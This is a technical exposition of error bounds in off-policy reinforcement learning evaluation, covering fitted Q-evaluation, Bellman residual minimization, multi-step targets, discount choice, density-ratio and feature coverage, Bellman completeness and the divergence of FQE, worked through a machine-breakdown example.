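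The same powers of γ appear when fitted Q-iteration is used to find the best policy. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) includes a lemma, going back to Munos (2007), that weights the starting error by γᴷ and an error made j iterations before the end by γʲ. The bound adds two averages of the absolute errors, one over paths that follow the optimal policy and one over paths that follow the greedy policies of the successive critics, so it can be twice as large as in evaluation.

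### Real rewards first, then the critic

If an analyst can run π for n steps, or simulate it accurately, the critic needs to predict only what comes afterwards:

estimate = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿf(sₙ,π) ].

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) lists the n-step return among the common ways to limit the bias that builds up when a critic learns from its own predictions. The rewards in this return are correct on average, so the remaining error is γⁿ times the critic's average value error at step n. If the value error is at most ε and γ = 0.99, the remaining error is at most 0.37ε after 100 steps and takes 459 steps to fall to 0.01ε. If ε bounds the Bellman error instead, the bound on the remaining error is γⁿε/(1−γ), which is 37ε after 100 steps and ε after 459.

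Using the critic after several real steps, instead of at the start, shrinks the worst-case error but can make a particular estimate worse. The critic that was exactly right about working machines and too high by 1 about broken ones gives the correct return when used at the start. After seven real steps, the machine is broken with probability 0.52, and the estimate is too high by 0.25 after discounting.

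Recorded trajectories are finite, which limits how many real rewards can follow a given step. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, bound the critic's error at step i of trajectories with L steps, and their bound includes a term in γᴸ⁻ⁱ for what happens after the recording ends. They conclude that the data must continue for on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps beyond step i. At γ = 0.99, γᴸ⁻ⁱ takes 459 steps to fall to 1%, so in a trajectory of 1,000 steps, only about the first 540 have enough recorded steps after them.

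The rewards in a multi-step target must come from π, but a log contains the behaviour policy's rewards, and treating them as π's adds another error. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show that a multi-step target deviates from Q^π by the sum of the advantages, under π, of the logged actions after the first, plus the critic's error at the end. When π is close to optimal, none of those advantages can be much above zero, so the deviations mostly have the same sign and do not average out.

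The careful and careless machine policies show how large this error can be. One careless step followed by careful running returns 0.47 less than careful running throughout. A perfect critic for the careful policy, used without any logged rewards, gives the true return of 5.26. If the analyst instead takes five steps of rewards from a log of careless running and then uses the same critic, the estimate is 3.90.

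An accurate simulator avoids this problem, while a learned model replaces it with the model errors described by the simulation lemma. Reweighting the log also works in principle, but its estimates have high variance. A more cautious option is to follow the log only while π might have taken the same actions. Xu and colleagues point out that a multi-step target still has Q^π as its solution if every state-action pair has a separate value and the weight on continuing through a logged action is at most π's probability of that action divided by the behaviour policy's.

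Their own method learns a policy rather than evaluating a fixed one. It continues through a logged action only when the critic's value for that action is at least as high as for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. In their robot simulations, 77% of the targets used a single logged reward, and none used more than six. This suggests that long stretches of a log that are safe to follow may be rare, at least under a rule this strict.

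### Mixing different lengths

Instead of choosing one n, an analyst can average over all of them, giving the n-step return weight (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹ for some λ between 0 and 1. This is the same as continuing π for one step and then stopping with probability 1−λ after each step, with the critic supplying the rest at the stopping point. The total weight on the critic is

Σₙ (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹γⁿ = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ).

At λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.83, so the mixture removes only about a sixth of a uniform value error. The mixture uses 20 real steps on average, and a fixed n of 20 would give a similar weight of 0.82.

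The gain is much larger if the analyst uses these returns as regression targets and repeats the fitting. Each regression then multiplies the previous error by the critic's weight κ instead of by γ, so errors of ε in every regression add up to at most ε/(1−κ). For the λ-mixture, this bound equals ε(1−γλ)/(1−γ).

| Target, at γ = 0.99 | Critic's weight | Limit on accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 real step (ordinary FQE) | 0.99 | 100ε |
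| 10 real steps | 0.90 | 10.5ε |
| 100 real steps | 0.37 | 1.6ε |
| Mixture, λ = 0.95 | 0.83 | 5.9ε |
| Mixture, λ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0ε |

The ε in the last column probably differs between rows, because a target containing more random rewards is noisier and so harder to fit. The rows also assume that every real step comes from π.

### Evaluating with a smaller discount factor

Another way to reduce the amplification is to evaluate π with a smaller discount factor than the one we care about. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the effective horizon, and with it the worst-case multiplier on a Bellman error, from 100 to 20. But it also changes the quantity being estimated. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the return falls by

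Σₜ (0.99ᵗ − 0.95ᵗ) E[rₜ],

which is anything from 0 to 80R_max. The upper end applies to a policy that earns the maximum reward at every step, whose return falls from 100R_max to 20R_max.

If the critic's Bellman error is at most ε, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changes the bound on the estimate's error from 100ε to 20ε plus the return lost by discounting more heavily. The lower discount factor therefore gives the better guarantee only if the lost return is less than 80ε. This requires ε to exceed the average reward, with each reward weighted by the discount weight it lost. For a policy that always earns R_max, the largest possible reward, ε would have to be larger than R_max.

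For the machine, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the multiplier on the Bellman error from 10 to 5, but it also reduces the return by 1.69, from 5.26 to 3.57. The change improves the guarantee only if the Bellman error is above 0.34 per step, which is about a third of what a working machine earns and large enough that few people would trust the critic.

If π earns about the same reward at every step, its return at 0.95 is about a fifth of its return at 0.99. Multiplying the 0.95 estimate by 5 therefore approximates the return at 0.99, but it also raises the error limit from 20ε back to the original 100ε.

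A smaller discount factor can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step for 20 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns 0.5 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 their returns are 18.2 and 50. At 0.95 they are 12.8 and 10, so the first policy ranks higher even if the critics are perfect.

A smaller discount factor can still be reasonable when the log is small. Values range up to R_max/(1−γ), so reducing γ shrinks the range the critic has to predict, and usually ε as well. In Jiang and Xie's guarantee for Bellman residual minimization, the error in the return scales with R_max/(1−γ)² if everything else stays the same, so going from 0.99 to 0.95 makes that factor 25 times smaller. If an analyst knows that the rewards arrive early, or that later rewards hardly differ between the policies being compared, this reduction may outweigh the error introduced by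 changing the discount. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the critic, which no longer predicts those later rewards.

### Finite horizons without discounting

Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps H, and analysts often evaluate them with γ = 1. Nothing then makes later errors count for less. For a deterministic chain of states whose final value is known, Xu and colleagues show that the value error at any step is exactly the sum of the one-step Bellman errors from there to the end. If each is at most ε, the estimated return can be off by Hε. If they behave like random noise with little correlation between steps, the typical error grows only with √H. With 1,000 steps and Bellman errors of 0.01, that is the difference between 10 and about 0.3. (With discounting, the growth levels off at a horizon of about 1/(1−γ).)

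Multi-step targets shorten the sum, but under the same noise model Xu and colleagues obtain a formula that shows how quickly logged actions can spoil the gain:

(typical error at the start)² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā².

L is the mean squared error against the n-step target, and Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets pass through. With H = 1,000 and L = 0.0001, the typical error is 0.32 for one-step targets. If L stays the same and the logged actions lose only 0.001 each on average (Ā = −0.001), two-step targets raise the typical error to 0.55.

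Two experiments with a "combination lock" test this accumulation directly. The lock is a row of H states, each with two actions, one that moves the agent forward and one that returns it to the first state. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the end. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained neural networks on it without discounting, using data that covered every state evenly. Networks trained on 1-step and 64-step targets fitted their targets about equally well, but the 1-step networks had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

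Xu and colleagues repeated the test with some wrong actions in the data. On clean data, the error of 1-step learning grew by three orders of magnitude as H rose from 512 to 4,096. If the error at each step had stayed the same size, a chain eight times longer would have multiplied the total by at most eight, so the errors at each step probably grew too. The 64-step targets avoided this growth in error on clean data, but failed once the data contained any wrong actions, even when 88% of the recorded windows had none. Both experiments concern learning the best policy rather than evaluating a given one, although errors add up in the same way along the correct path.

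In practice ε also depends on H, because a longer task has larger totals to predict. *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) studies FQE on n recorded episodes of T steps, with no discount and rewards between −1 and 1. In this setting, FQE runs one regression per step, working backwards from the last. Each regression predicts a total of up to T, so its error should be of order T/√n. If all T errors had the same sign, they would add up to order T²/√n, which is the rate in several earlier analyses.

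Wang and colleagues show that in the leading term the variances of these errors add, rather than the errors themselves, which lowers the rate to T^1.5/√n. If the function class can also represent the density ratio at every step, the rate improves to T/√n, which matches the best known result for small problems with a separate value for each state-action pair. One would also expect this rate if the noise followed π's own path, because the variances of the one-step surprises along a path sum to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most T².

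| Rate | Growth in the error from T = 20 to T = 200 | Episodes needed for the same error relative to the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| T²/√n | 100-fold | 100 times as many |
| T^1.5/√n | 32-fold | 10 times as many |
| T/√n | 10-fold | the same number |

These rates apply only to large logs, because the bounds also contain a term of order T³/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. That term is smaller than T^1.5/√n only when the number of episodes, n, exceeds T³. For T = 200 that is 8 million episodes, a rough figure because it omits the constants. In the same paper's simulations, with 200 to 2,000 episodes and horizons from 20 to 200, the error still grew roughly in proportion to T. The published plots of that result cover an easy case, with one state variable and a target policy identical to the behaviour policy.

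### As the discount factor approaches 1

For tasks that never end, the bound on FQE error accumulated over K regressions, ε(1−γᴷ)/(1−γ), tends to Kε as γ approaches 1, so it grows with every further regression. The critic's overall level also becomes harder to determine, because the Bellman error from adding a constant c to Q^π shrinks to zero. In the limit, both Q^π and Q^π + c satisfy the Bellman equation.

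Discounting shrinks a critic's errors partly by changing the units. If the critic's Bellman error is at most ε, its estimate of the average reward per step, (1−γ)J(π), is within ε of the true value at every γ below 1. The remaining difficulty is finding a critic with a small Bellman error when the fitted values keep growing.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, work out what this costs when the aim is to learn a policy with the highest average reward. Without a discount they expect the fitted functions to grow without limit, so they let the allowed range increase with each iteration. They also multiply the function fitted at iteration k by k/(k+2), which pulls it back towards the starting function of zero. Apart from a constant that depends on the data's coverage, the policy's shortfall in average reward is then at most

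(8/(K+2)) × (starting error) + (2K/3) × (largest regression error).

Unlike in the discounted case, more iterations eventually make this bound worse. The best number of iterations, K, scales as one over the square root of the regression error, so a regression error 100 times smaller improves the bound only tenfold.

For the whole bound to shrink in proportion to 1/K, the regression errors must shrink as 1/K². The range of the fitted functions grows in proportion to K, so the error of a regression on n records is of order K/√n, and n must grow as K⁶. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore requires a million times as much data. Normalizing the functions at each iteration reduces that to 10,000 times as much.

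## What if the error is bounded only on the logged data?

The bounds so far assumed a limit on the critic's error everywhere, or on average over the state-action pairs π visits. Training provides neither limit, because regression makes the squared error small on average over the logged records and can leave large errors where records are scarce. But by the telescoping identity, the error in the return depends on the average Bellman error over the state-action pairs π visits.

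Suppose recording usually stops soon after a machine breaks, so only 5% of the records show a broken machine. Under π, the machine is broken for 47% of the discounted time. If the critic's root-mean-square Bellman error on these records is 0.1, its estimate of the return can be off by 2.19 when the true return is 5.26. If the Bellman error were instead 0.1 under π's occupancy, the estimate could be off by at most 1.0.

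The link between the two averages is the density ratio, w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), where d^D is the data distribution. For working machines it is 0.526/0.95 = 0.55, and for broken ones 0.474/0.05 = 9.47. Weighting the data by w turns an average over the log into an average over π's visits:

E_{d^π}[g] = E_{d^D}[w g], for any function g,

as long as the data distribution includes every pair that π visits.

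### The standard bound

Write b for the Bellman error and ε for its root-mean-square size on the data, and let C be the largest value of w. Jiang and Xie start from the telescoping identity and relax it step by step:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| = (1/(1−γ)) × |E_{d^π}[b]|

≤ (1/(1−γ)) × √( E_{d^π}[b²] )

= (1/(1−γ)) × √( E_{d^D}[w b²] )

≤ (√C/(1−γ)) × ε.

The second line holds because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the root-mean-square. The third line changes the distribution, and the last line replaces every w with its largest value. For the machine, C is 9.47 and √C is 3.08, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 limits the error in the return to 10 × 3.08 × 0.1 = 3.08.

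C is the simplest coverage coefficient, and many papers call it the concentrability coefficient. In Jiang and Xie's guarantee for BRM, the error in the return grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of records, so doubling C doubles the number of records needed for the same guarantee.

This factor is small compared with the weights needed to reweight whole episodes. Jiang and Xie give the example of a process with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy picks at random and π always takes the same action. Half the records show π's action, so C is 2 however long the task lasts, but only one episode in 2ᴴ follows π for H steps.

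With coverage, a small error on the data limits the error in the return, but that small error may not be achievable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a bounded C and a function class containing Q^π are not enough for efficient evaluation.

### The exact worst case

A sharper bound comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to the weighted average, as Xie and Jiang do:

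|E_{d^π}[b]| = |E_{d^D}[w b]| ≤ √( E_{d^D}[w²] ) × ε.

Dividing by 1−γ gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (ε/(1−γ)) × √( E_{d^D}[w²] ).

The two sides are equal when b is proportional to w, that is, when

b = ± ε w / √( E_{d^D}[w²] ).

An error at a given state-action pair affects the estimated return in proportion to d^π, while its squared size counts against ε in proportion to d^D. For a given ε, the estimate is therefore furthest off when the error is large at pairs that π visits often and the log rarely contains. Any such error pattern b is possible, because the exact Q-function of a process with rewards r + b is a critic with that error. So without further restrictions on the critic, this bound is the exact worst case.

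For the machine, the data average of w² is 0.95 × 0.55² + 0.05 × 9.47² = 4.78, and its square root is 2.19. Multiplying that by the effective horizon of 10 and the root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives the worst error in the return, which is also 2.19. All four patterns below have a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1 on the data.

| Pattern | Bellman error, working | Bellman error, broken | Error in the return |
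|---|---|---|---|
| Working state only | 0.103 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Same in both states | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Broken state only | 0 | 0.447 | 2.12 |
| Proportional to w | 0.025 | 0.433 | 2.19 |

The worst critic values a working machine at 7.45 instead of 5.26, and a broken one at 4.33 instead of 0. Nearly all the harm comes from the broken state, which appears in one record in twenty.

No critic reaches the 3.08 allowed by the standard bound, because the bound relies on two replacements that can't both be exact for the machine. Replacing the average with the root-mean-square is exact only if b has the same value wherever π goes, while replacing w with C is exact only if b is zero except where w is largest.

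As the share of broken machines in the log falls, both limits grow.

| Broken machines in the log | Exact worst case | Standard √C bound |
|---|---|---|
| 47.4% (same as π's occupancy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| 5% | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| 1% | 4.77 | 6.88 |
| 0.1% | 15.0 | 21.8 |

At 1%, the worst critic values a working machine at 10.03 and a broken one at 9.94. So a critic can ignore breakdowns almost completely and still have a root-mean-square Bellman error of only 0.1 on the log. If we know that returns lie between 0 and 10 and clip the critic to that range, the estimate can be at most 4.74 too high, but this bound comes entirely from the clipping.

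Collecting the log with π doesn't necessarily make w equal to 1. If π runs each machine for 100 steps and every step counts equally, about 90% of the records show a broken machine, because most machines break early. Working machines are now scarce in the log, with w = 5.26, and the worst error in the return is 1.74. Weighting later steps less, in line with the discount, would make the log match π's occupancy.

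If the known bound on the logged data is for the value error instead, the same argument works with the distribution of π's starting pairs in place of d^π, and the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears. The machine always starts in the working state, and 95% of the records are from that state, so a root-mean-square value error of 0.1 on the data limits the error in the return to 0.103. If the starting pairs made up only 1% of the records, in the same proportions as in π's starting distribution, the limit would be ten times the root-mean-square value error.

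### Largest ratio, average ratio and ratio at each step

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of density ratios as coverage coefficients to work on policy learning by Munos and others in 2007 and 2008. Bounds of that time typically used the largest ratio over all possible sequences of policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this amounts to requiring adequate coverage of all state-action pairs, and that newer analyses of policy learning require coverage only of the best policy. Evaluation is simpler in this respect because only coverage of π matters.

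*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaces the largest ratio, C, with the average of the squared ratio, w², over the data. This average is at most C, because E[w²] ≤ C × E[w] and w averages 1 over the data. It also equals the average of w over π's visits, which is the form *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

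The gain is large when π rarely visits the poorly covered pairs. Suppose π spends 1% of its time at pairs where w is 1,000, and w is close to 1 elsewhere. Then C is 1,000 but the average of w² is about 11, so the multiplier on the error falls from 31.6 to 3.3.

Farahmand and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a policy that drifts towards one end of a chain of N equally logged states. The largest ratio approaches N, while the square root of the average squared ratio approaches √N. This comparison overstates the gain for the bounds above, which also take the square root of C. If π spends all its time in one of N equally logged states, w is N there and 0 elsewhere, so C and the average of w² both equal N, and both bounds multiply the error by √N.

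FQE needs stricter coverage, because an error made j regressions before the end affects the estimate through the pairs that π reaches at step j. The data must therefore cover the distribution at each step, not just the overall occupancy. In the worst case, each regression has its own error pattern, the one that most affects the estimate through the corresponding step. For the machine, with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in every regression and the 95/5 log, this raises the limit from 2.19 to about 2.34.

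The difference can be far greater. Xie and Jiang consider a long deterministic chain of states with one action and data that match π's occupancy exactly, so that C is 1. At any single step, π is in one particular state, which makes up at most 1−γ of the data, so the ratio of π's probability of being in that state to the data's is at least 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and a root-mean-square error of ε in each regression, the worst-case total error for FQE is about 2,000ε, compared with 100ε for a single critic with a Bellman error of ε. The total reaches 2,000ε only if each regression errs at a different state, the one that affects the estimate at that point in the sequence. If all the regressions make the same error, which is more likely when they reuse one log, the worst-case total is again 100ε.

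### When the log lacks a pair that π visits

If d^D is zero at a pair that π visits, w is infinite there, which makes both bounds infinite. Fujimoto and colleagues show with a two-state example that the error really can be unbounded. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The log contains a single transition, from s₀ to s₁. A critic with f(s₀) = M and f(s₁) = M/γ has a Bellman error of M − γ × M/γ = 0 on that transition for any M. If episodes start in s₀, the estimated return is wrong by M, and the error can't be detected from the log.

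A critic can also have a large Bellman error on the logged data and still estimate the return exactly. For example, a critic with f(s₀) = 0 and f(s₁) = −M/γ has a Bellman error of M on the only logged transition, but its estimate of the return is correct.

The same thing happens to the machine if recording stops at the moment of breakdown. The log still contains transitions from working to broken, but no record of what a broken machine earns. For any number c, the critic

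f(broken) = c, f(working) = 5.26 + 0.474c

has no Bellman error on working machines, and it overstates the return by 0.474c. With c = 10, both states have a value of 10, as if machines never broke. More records of the same kind would not help, because every value of c fits them equally well. A few records of broken machines earning nothing would settle the matter.

The value of c depends on the training method. In FQE, it comes from the starting function and from what the fitted function extrapolates from working machines. BRM may change the value of the unlogged state only to make the logged one consistent. In experiments with data from a different policy, Fujimoto and colleagues found that methods that directly minimize the Bellman error reached nearly zero Bellman error on the logged data but still had large value errors, even at the logged pairs.

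A pair missing from the log does no harm if π never reaches it. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore require that π can reach the missing pair from some logged pair. A critic can then have zero Bellman error on all the logged data and still have a value error of any chosen size at a logged pair.

### Coverage measured through the function class

Density ratios allow for a critic that can be wrong at each pair independently. Most critics can't, because they share parameters across pairs. An analyst who knows how the errors are tied together can replace E_{d^D}[w²] by a smaller coefficient:

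C_avg = the largest value of (E_{d^π}[b_f])² / E_{d^D}[b_f²] over all critics f in the class,

where b_f is the Bellman error of f. The error in the return is then at most √C_avg × ε/(1−γ). If the class allows every possible error pattern, C_avg is the data average of w² again.

Suppose the state includes the year a machine was built, the log covers only last year's machines, and π will run this year's. The density ratio is infinite because π will visit none of the logged states. But if machines from both years behave alike and the critic's values don't depend on the year, its Bellman error is the same on a new machine as on an old one. With the 95/5 log, the coefficient is 4.78, the same as if the year were not recorded.

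In the linear case, f(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where φ(s,a) is a list of d known features and θ a list of d fitted coefficients. Assume Bellman completeness, meaning that T^π turns any function in the class into another one in the class. The Bellman error is then also linear in the features, b = φᵀu for some u. Its average under π is φ̄ᵀu, where φ̄ is the average feature list under d^π, and its mean square on the data is uᵀΣu, where Σ = E_{d^D}[φφᵀ]. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more gives

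C_avg ≤ φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄.

So the data only have to cover one direction, the mean feature of π, and not every pair that π visits. (If each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to the data average of w².)

For linear function classes, Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove an upper bound on FQE's error that depends on this measure, and a lower bound for any estimator that nearly matches it when the log is large. Under their assumptions, then, no other method can avoid the error caused by poor coverage of the mean feature.

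Their example has two states, one that always earns 1 under π and one that always earns 0. Each of π's actions has its own feature, [1, 0] in the good state and [0, 1] in the bad one. The logged actions have mixed features, [z, 1−z] and [1−z, z], and the log contains both states equally often. When π starts in the good state, the coefficient is

1 + 1/(2z−1)².

At z = 0.75 this is 5, so the error can be 2.2 times as large as with perfect coverage, even if the log never contains either of π's actions. At z = 0.6 the error can be 5.1 times as large. At z = 0.5 the two logged features are identical, so the values of the good and bad states cannot be told apart, however much data is logged.

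### What feature coverage leaves out

Covering the mean feature bounds the error in the estimated return but guarantees little else. For example, suppose a machine has a dial, the reward depends linearly on its setting x, and the features are 1 and x. The logged settings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the start of each episode, π turns the dial to +10 or −10 with equal probability and leaves it there. Its mean feature is [1, 0], so the coefficient is 1, the smallest possible value, even though the log may contain no settings near 10.

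This works because the errors at π's two settings cancel. With a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1 on the log, the slope of the Bellman error in x can be as large as 0.1, which produces errors of +1 at one setting and −1 at the other, for an average of zero. But if someone uses the same critic to evaluate a policy that always sets the dial to +10, the mean feature becomes [1, 10] and the coefficient 101, so the limit on the error in the return is ten times as large.

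Jiang and Xie note that, in general, this kind of coverage doesn't guarantee that the critic's value errors are small at individual states. That guarantee requires the data to bound the mean squared Bellman error along π's path from the states of interest. In the linear case, this means the data must cover every feature direction that π uses. For the dial, the corresponding coefficient is 100 instead of 1.

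Feature coverage also depends on Bellman completeness, and the year-of-manufacture example shows how the estimate can be wrong without it. If this year's machines survive each step with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, their return is 3.57. A critic that ignores the year and is perfect for last year's machines still estimates 5.26. Its Bellman error on the log is zero and the calculated coefficient is unchanged, but the estimate is too high by 1.69. The log has no data on this year's machines, so the estimate relies on the assumption that similar features mean similar behaviour.

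Completeness matters even when the class contains Q^π. In a variant of Fujimoto and colleagues' example, s₁ leads back to itself, and a single feature equals 1 at s₀ and 1/γ at s₁. The true values are all zero, so θ = 0 represents them perfectly. At γ = 0.99, π's mean feature is 1.01 and the mean-feature formula gives 1.02, which suggests nearly perfect coverage. Yet every θ has zero Bellman error on the logged transition, so the estimated return can be wrong by any amount. The formula fails because its derivation assumes that the Bellman error is the same multiple of the feature at both states, but the multiple is zero at s₀ and nonzero at s₁ unless θ = 0.

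Amortila and colleagues propose a coefficient for this harder case, in which the class contains Q^π but may not be complete. They study LSTDQ, a method that chooses θ so that the Bellman error on the data is uncorrelated with every feature. Their coefficient is

(1−γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀, with A = E_{d^D}[ φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,π))ᵀ ],

where φ₀ is the average feature list at the start of an episode and φ(s′,π) the average feature list for π's actions in the next state. The matrix A records how the features change from one step to the next in the data, so the coefficient measures whether the data cover the path that the features would take under those fitted dynamics. In the two-state example A is 1 × (1 − γ/γ) = 0, and the coefficient is infinite, as it should be. When the class is complete, it reduces to the mean-feature formula.

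An earlier candidate was one over A's smallest singular value. Amortila and colleagues object that merely rescaling the features changes this number, and that it doesn't depend on where episodes start.

All of these coefficients assume that the error in the return grows at most in proportion to the error on the data. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, study a case where no finite multiplier exists but a small error on the log still limits the error at the policies' actions. Each action is a whole curve, such as a robot's movement path, and the policies choose smooth curves while the log contains rougher ones. In their two-state example, every curve the policies choose lies some distance from every logged curve, so density ratios are useless. The critic's error at the chosen curves is still at most a constant times the 8/9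 power of the logged error. Reducing the logged error 1,000-fold reduces this bound about 460-fold. The result concerns the errors of single regressions in policy learning, and it requires smooth policies and a limit on how strongly the critic's error can vary with the shape of the curve.

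## Can enough data and a suitable function class keep the critic's error small?

More data reduces a critic's Bellman error if the log covers the state-action pairs that π visits and the function class is Bellman complete. Realizability, here meaning that the class contains Q^π, is enough for ordinary regression but not for policy evaluation. FQE can diverge even with a realizable class and infinite data, and for some processes no method can evaluate π from a log of feasible size.

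### How FQE and BRM fit a critic

In *Q-MMR*, Li and Jiang (2026) call fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) the canonical way to evaluate a policy with a general function class, citing Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) among other sources.

1. Choose a function class F and a starting function f₀, usually zero.
2. For each logged record (s, a, r, s′), compute the target r + γf_{k−1}(s′,π). This uses the actions π would take in s′, whatever action the log shows there.
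3. Let f_k be the function in F with the smallest average squared distance from the targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k = K, then average f_K over the start states and π's actions there.

The targets are noisy because s′ is random, but least squares finds their average, which is T^π f_{k−1}. Each round is an ordinary regression, so any supervised learning method can be used.

BRM instead looks for a single function with a small mean squared Bellman error on the data. The obvious loss to minimize is the average of

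(f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))²,

with f free to change in both places. Jiang and Xie show why this is wrong. The expected loss equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of r + γf(s′,π) given the state and action. In ordinary regression the noise in the labels doesn't depend on the prediction, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss. Here the noise depends on f, and the loss favours critics that give all possible next states similar values.

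The machine example shows how much this can distort the estimate. In an unlimited log where 5% of the records show a broken machine, the true Q-function (5.26 for working, 0 for broken) has a loss of 1.92, all of it from uncertainty about whether the machine will break. A critic that values a working machine at 9.40 and a broken one at 9.27 has the smallest loss, about 0.05. The return estimated from this critic is 4.13 too high, and more data would not correct the error.

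Baird proposed a remedy in 1995. If each record had two independent next states, the analyst could compute the error once with each and multiply the two, and the average of the product would be the mean squared Bellman error. This gives the difficulty its name, the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply the second next state, but a log has only one. (If the process is deterministic the variance is zero and the obvious loss is correct.)

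For logged data, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed estimating the variance and subtracting it. A second function g is fitted to the same targets, and BRM then solves

min over f of max over g of [ average (f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))² − average (g(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))² ].

The best g is T^π f, and its remaining loss equals the unwanted variance. For the machine, the difference is now 0 for the true Q-function and about 0.045 for the flat critic, so BRM selects the true Q-function.

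The repair works only if the class that g is chosen from contains T^π f for every f in F. If f and g are both chosen from F, this condition is Bellman completeness. The minimax problem is also harder to solve than a sequence of regressions. With linear functions it has the same closed-form solution as LSTDQ, but Jiang and Xie note that with neural networks it is less clear whether it can be solved efficiently.

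### What completeness and coverage guarantee

Suppose F is Bellman complete and finite, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the log has n independent records. Jiang and Xie's argument for BRM compares the fitted critic with Q^π. The measured loss of Q^π is close to zero, and the fitted critic's loss can't be higher, because Q^π was available. Completeness ensures that the measured loss is close to the true mean squared Bellman error for every function in F at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted critic's root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is therefore at most a constant times

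(R_max/(1−γ)) × √( ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. Multiplying by √C/(1−γ), as in the standard coverage bound, gives the error in the return:

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × (R_max/(1−γ)²) × √( C ln(|F|/δ) / n ).

Halving the error takes four times as many records. The bound is most sensitive to the discount factor. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, so keeping the same absolute accuracy takes 10,000 times as many records. Because the largest possible return also grows tenfold, keeping the same accuracy relative to that return takes 100 times as many records.

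The size of the function class matters least. Going from a million functions to a billion raises ln|F| from 13.8 to 20.7, which requires about 1.5 times as much data. For a linear class, the number of features replaces ln|F|. FQE has a similar guarantee, but the logged data must cover the state-action pairs π reaches at each step separately.

### Why a richer class can be worse

Enlarging the function class can make completeness harder to satisfy, because the class must also contain the Bellman image of every function added. By contrast, when a classifier underfits, its designer can try a larger model, because the best function in a larger class is at least as good.

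Adding a function to a class that contains Q^π can raise the class's inherent Bellman error. For example, one class consists of all functions that give a broken machine the value 0 and a working one any value θ. It contains Q^π, and it is complete because T^π turns θ into 1 + 0.81θ and leaves the broken value at 0. Suppose we add a single function with value 0 for working and 1 for broken. Its Bellman image is 1.09 for working and 0.9 for broken. On the log with 5% broken machines, the nearest function in the larger class misses this image by a root-mean-square error of 0.20, so the inherent Bellman error rises from 0 to 0.20. FQE would recover in this case, because one regression leads back to the original class, but the guarantee no longer applies.

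An analyst therefore can't settle doubts about completeness by choosing a bigger network. Jiang and Xie list some cases in which completeness holds. One is a process whose rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in known features, because the Bellman image of any function is then linear in the same features. Another is a class that gives one value to each group of equivalent states. An analyst with a short list of candidate processes, one of them correct, can build a nearly complete class by repeatedly adding every function's Bellman image under every candidate. Outside such cases, completeness is hard to justify. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, describes it as widely considered too strong to hold in practice.

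### How FQE diverges with infinite data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 what can happen without completeness. In the simplest version of their example, π moves from a first state to a second and then stays there. The critic has one parameter, θ, and its values are θ in the first state and 2θ in the second. Let γ = 0.99, with rewards of −0.98 in the first state and 0.02 in the second. The true values are then 1 and 2, so θ = 1 represents Q^π exactly.

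Suppose the log is unlimited and shows both states equally often. From a current value θ, the regression targets are −0.98 + 1.98θ in the first state and 0.02 + 1.98θ in the second. The least-squares fit gives

θ_new = −0.188 + 1.188θ, or θ_new − 1 = 1.188(θ − 1).

Each regression multiplies the error by 1.188. Starting from θ = 0, FQE reaches θ = −4.6 after 10 regressions and about −5,500 after 50. Poor coverage doesn't cause this divergence. If episodes start in the first state, π spends 1% of its discounted time there and 99% in the second state, so the largest density ratio is only 1.98.

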